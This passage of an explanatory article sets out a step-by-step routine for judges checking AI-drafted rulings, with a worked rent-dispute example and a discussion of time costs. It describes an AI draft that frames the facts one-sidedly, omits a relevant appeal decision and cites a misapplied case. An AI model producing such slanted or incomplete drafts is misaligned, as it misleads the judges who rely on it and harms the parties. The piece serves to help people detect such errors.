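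| 4. Ask for the best case for each side, then for a draft | One-sided framing | Mistakes the judge and the tool share |
| 5. Open every cited source and read around the passage | Invented cases, misquotations, misstated rulings | Missing authorities |
| 6. Trace decisive facts to the original evidence | Misheard words, invented facts | Facts that the draft and the judge's note both omit |
| 7. In serious cases, have a colleague read the file, then the draft | Omissions and slanted facts | Errors that mislead both readers |
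| 8. Compare the final text with the checked version, then sign | Late changes, the wrong draft | Anything the earlier steps missed |

In the dispute over unpaid rent, the judge might write a note before reading the AI draft: "Three months unpaid, but no heating all winter. Does that reduce the rent?" She then searches the case law herself and finds an appeal decision on defective heating. The draft opens with the missed payments, calls the lack of heating an excuse and does not mention the appeal decision. She would probably have overlooked both faults if she had read the draft first.

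When she opens the citations, she finds that one case is real but concerns a shop lease, which falls under different rules. The draft also says the tenant never complained, and the transcript supports this with the line "I didn't tell him in November." Because the case depends on this sentence, she plays the recording and hears "I did tell him in November." She does not need to replay the whole hearing, but she would miss an error in a passage that seemed unimportant.

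Step 5 is the most dependable because a source either contains the quoted words or does not. Steps 2 and 4 have weaker support. Experiments on deciding first gave mixed results, and arguments for both sides can still contain the same error. Schlegel suggests that judges begin with issues whose answers they already know. This is a good way to learn where a tool fails, but a run of easy successes could also lead them to stop checking.

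The routine can use up the time the tool saves. If a draft cites ten sources and each takes six minutes to check, step 5 alone takes an hour. A judge who could write the ruling in 90 minutes would gain little, and might do better to write it herself and use the assistant only to improve the wording. She would then mainly need to check that the edits had not changed her meaning.

The last step guards against the filing mistakes both federal judges described. A court's filing system could reject a ruling until a named person confirms that the checks are complete. This would prevent accidental releases, but a clerk could still confirm checks she had not made.
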